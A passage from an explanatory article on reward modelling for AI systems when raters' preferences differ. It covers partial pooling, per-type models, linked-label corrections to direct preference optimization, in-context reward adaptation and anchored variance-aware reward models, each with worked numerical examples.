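Partial pooling still requires a representative sample of raters from the population of interest. If a new user comes from a group missing from the data, their estimate starts from the wrong average and may take many labels to correct. Which questions a rater answers must also be unrelated to their preferences. If most raters make the same mistake, the method pulls everyone's estimate towards it.

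Even when these assumptions hold, shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average but not for everybody. If the rater in the table really chooses formal answers only 20 percent of the time, the estimate of 47 percent after five labels is much less accurate than the 20 percent based on this rater's labels alone. People with unusual tastes therefore have to supply more evidence than others before a system treats them correctly.

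The shape of the distribution matters too. In population 2 there are only two types, so an analyst who knows this can learn about a rater very quickly. The probability that a rater belongs to a type is proportional to the type's share of the population multiplied by the probability that someone of that type would give the rater's labels. After one label for y₂, the probability that the rater belongs to the minority is

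(0.3 × 0.998) / (0.3 × 0.998 + 0.7 × 0.144),

or 75 percent. After two such labels it is 95 percent.

Chidambaram and colleagues use this calculation to train a separate language model for each type. Their algorithm starts with a guess about the types, calculates how likely each rater is to belong to each one, retrains the models with these probabilities as weights, and repeats. They tested it on 1,500 simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 survey questions. The best model for each country predicted 73.5 percent of its preferences on average, compared with 73.0 percent for one model trained on everyone. The separate models favoured the preferred answers by wider margins, but training four models instead of one improved accuracy only slightly.

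### Reward models that use linked choices

Developers who want one model for everyone can use linked labels to get closer to the average reward. Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to direct preference optimization that needs only one extra label from the same rater for each comparison.

A simple version shows how such a correction can work. Suppose half of the raters favour y₁ by 2 and half favour y₂ by 1, so the average reward favours y₁ by 0.5. Because σ flattens out, y₁ wins only 57.5 percent of comparisons, and the usual method gives it a score just 0.30 higher. If m is the average difference in reward and v is its variance across raters, the win rate is approximately

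σ(m) + ½σ″(m)v,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Repeated labels show how much raters' choice probabilities vary, which gives an estimate of v. Solving for m then gives 0.51, very close to the true value. The approximation works less well when raters disagree strongly. In such cases, as populations 2 and 3 show, two labels per rater may not even reveal which answer is better on average.

If every type of rater labels every pair, developers can find the average reward exactly. In the example, both types choose y₁ in 23.7 percent of cases and both choose y₂ in 8.7 percent. The logarithm of the ratio of these figures is 1, the sum of the two types' reward differences, 2 and −1. Dividing this sum by two, the number of types, gives the average of 0.5.

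However, this calculation leaves out the 68 percent of cases in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that any method that trains the language model directly and is sure to find the right answer with enough data must discard these cases. The share discarded grows quickly with the number of types. If ten types each choose y₁ 60 percent of the time, they are unanimous in only 0.6 percent of cases. Developers can avoid discarding data by fitting a separate reward model for each type, but they then have to train and store all the models.

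Another way to personalise a reward model, which takes less computation, is to give it a few of a new person's comparisons and let it adapt without further training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) analyses a simplified version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and proves that the model's predictions can remain biased for some people however many comparisons it is given.

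The bias arises because the network averages each person's labels and then applies the same linear rule to everyone. Suppose the two answers in each pair differ by one unit on a single feature. If choices count as +1 or −1, someone with a weight of θ has an average label of tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. A linear rule that correctly converts an average of 0.46 to a weight of 1 would convert 0.96 to a weight of 2.1 instead of 4. The model would then predict that the second person chooses their preferred answer 89 percent of the time, when the true figure is 98 percent.

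Sun and colleagues remove the bias by also recording how long people take to decide, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. They report that this made predictions considerably more robust on simulated and real decisions. But response times also depend on the length of the answers and on distractions.

Sun and colleagues conclude that adaptation from comparisons alone is impossible, even with more powerful networks, but this is stronger than their proof supports. Like them, Chidambaram and colleagues assume that rewards are a weighted sum of features, and they show that enough varied comparisons then determine a person's weights. The labels therefore contain the missing information, and a network that could apply a nonlinear rule might recover it.

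Developers can also ask about single answers instead of pairs. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a model in which the value of an answer follows a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. A controversial answer has a large s. Comparisons alone cannot determine r and s, because doubling both for every answer leaves all win rates unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two *anchors*, which are labels that record whether an answer is above a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of positive labels, then

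s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "excellent". If 69 percent of people call an answer at least acceptable and 31 percent call it excellent, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the figures are 60 and 40 percent, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 2, so opinions are more divided.

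On four data sets with divided preferences, Fang and colleagues found that anchors improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them. Their anchor labels came from other reward models and AI judges. Such labels are cheap but may reflect those systems' standards of quality instead of people's. Asking raters would avoid this problem, but they would need to mean the same thing by "acceptable" and "excellent". If half of them have stricter standards, an answer that everybody values equally will look controversial. Developers could detect strict raters by asking each one about many answers, but a rater who calls few answers excellent may have high standards or may get less out of the answers.
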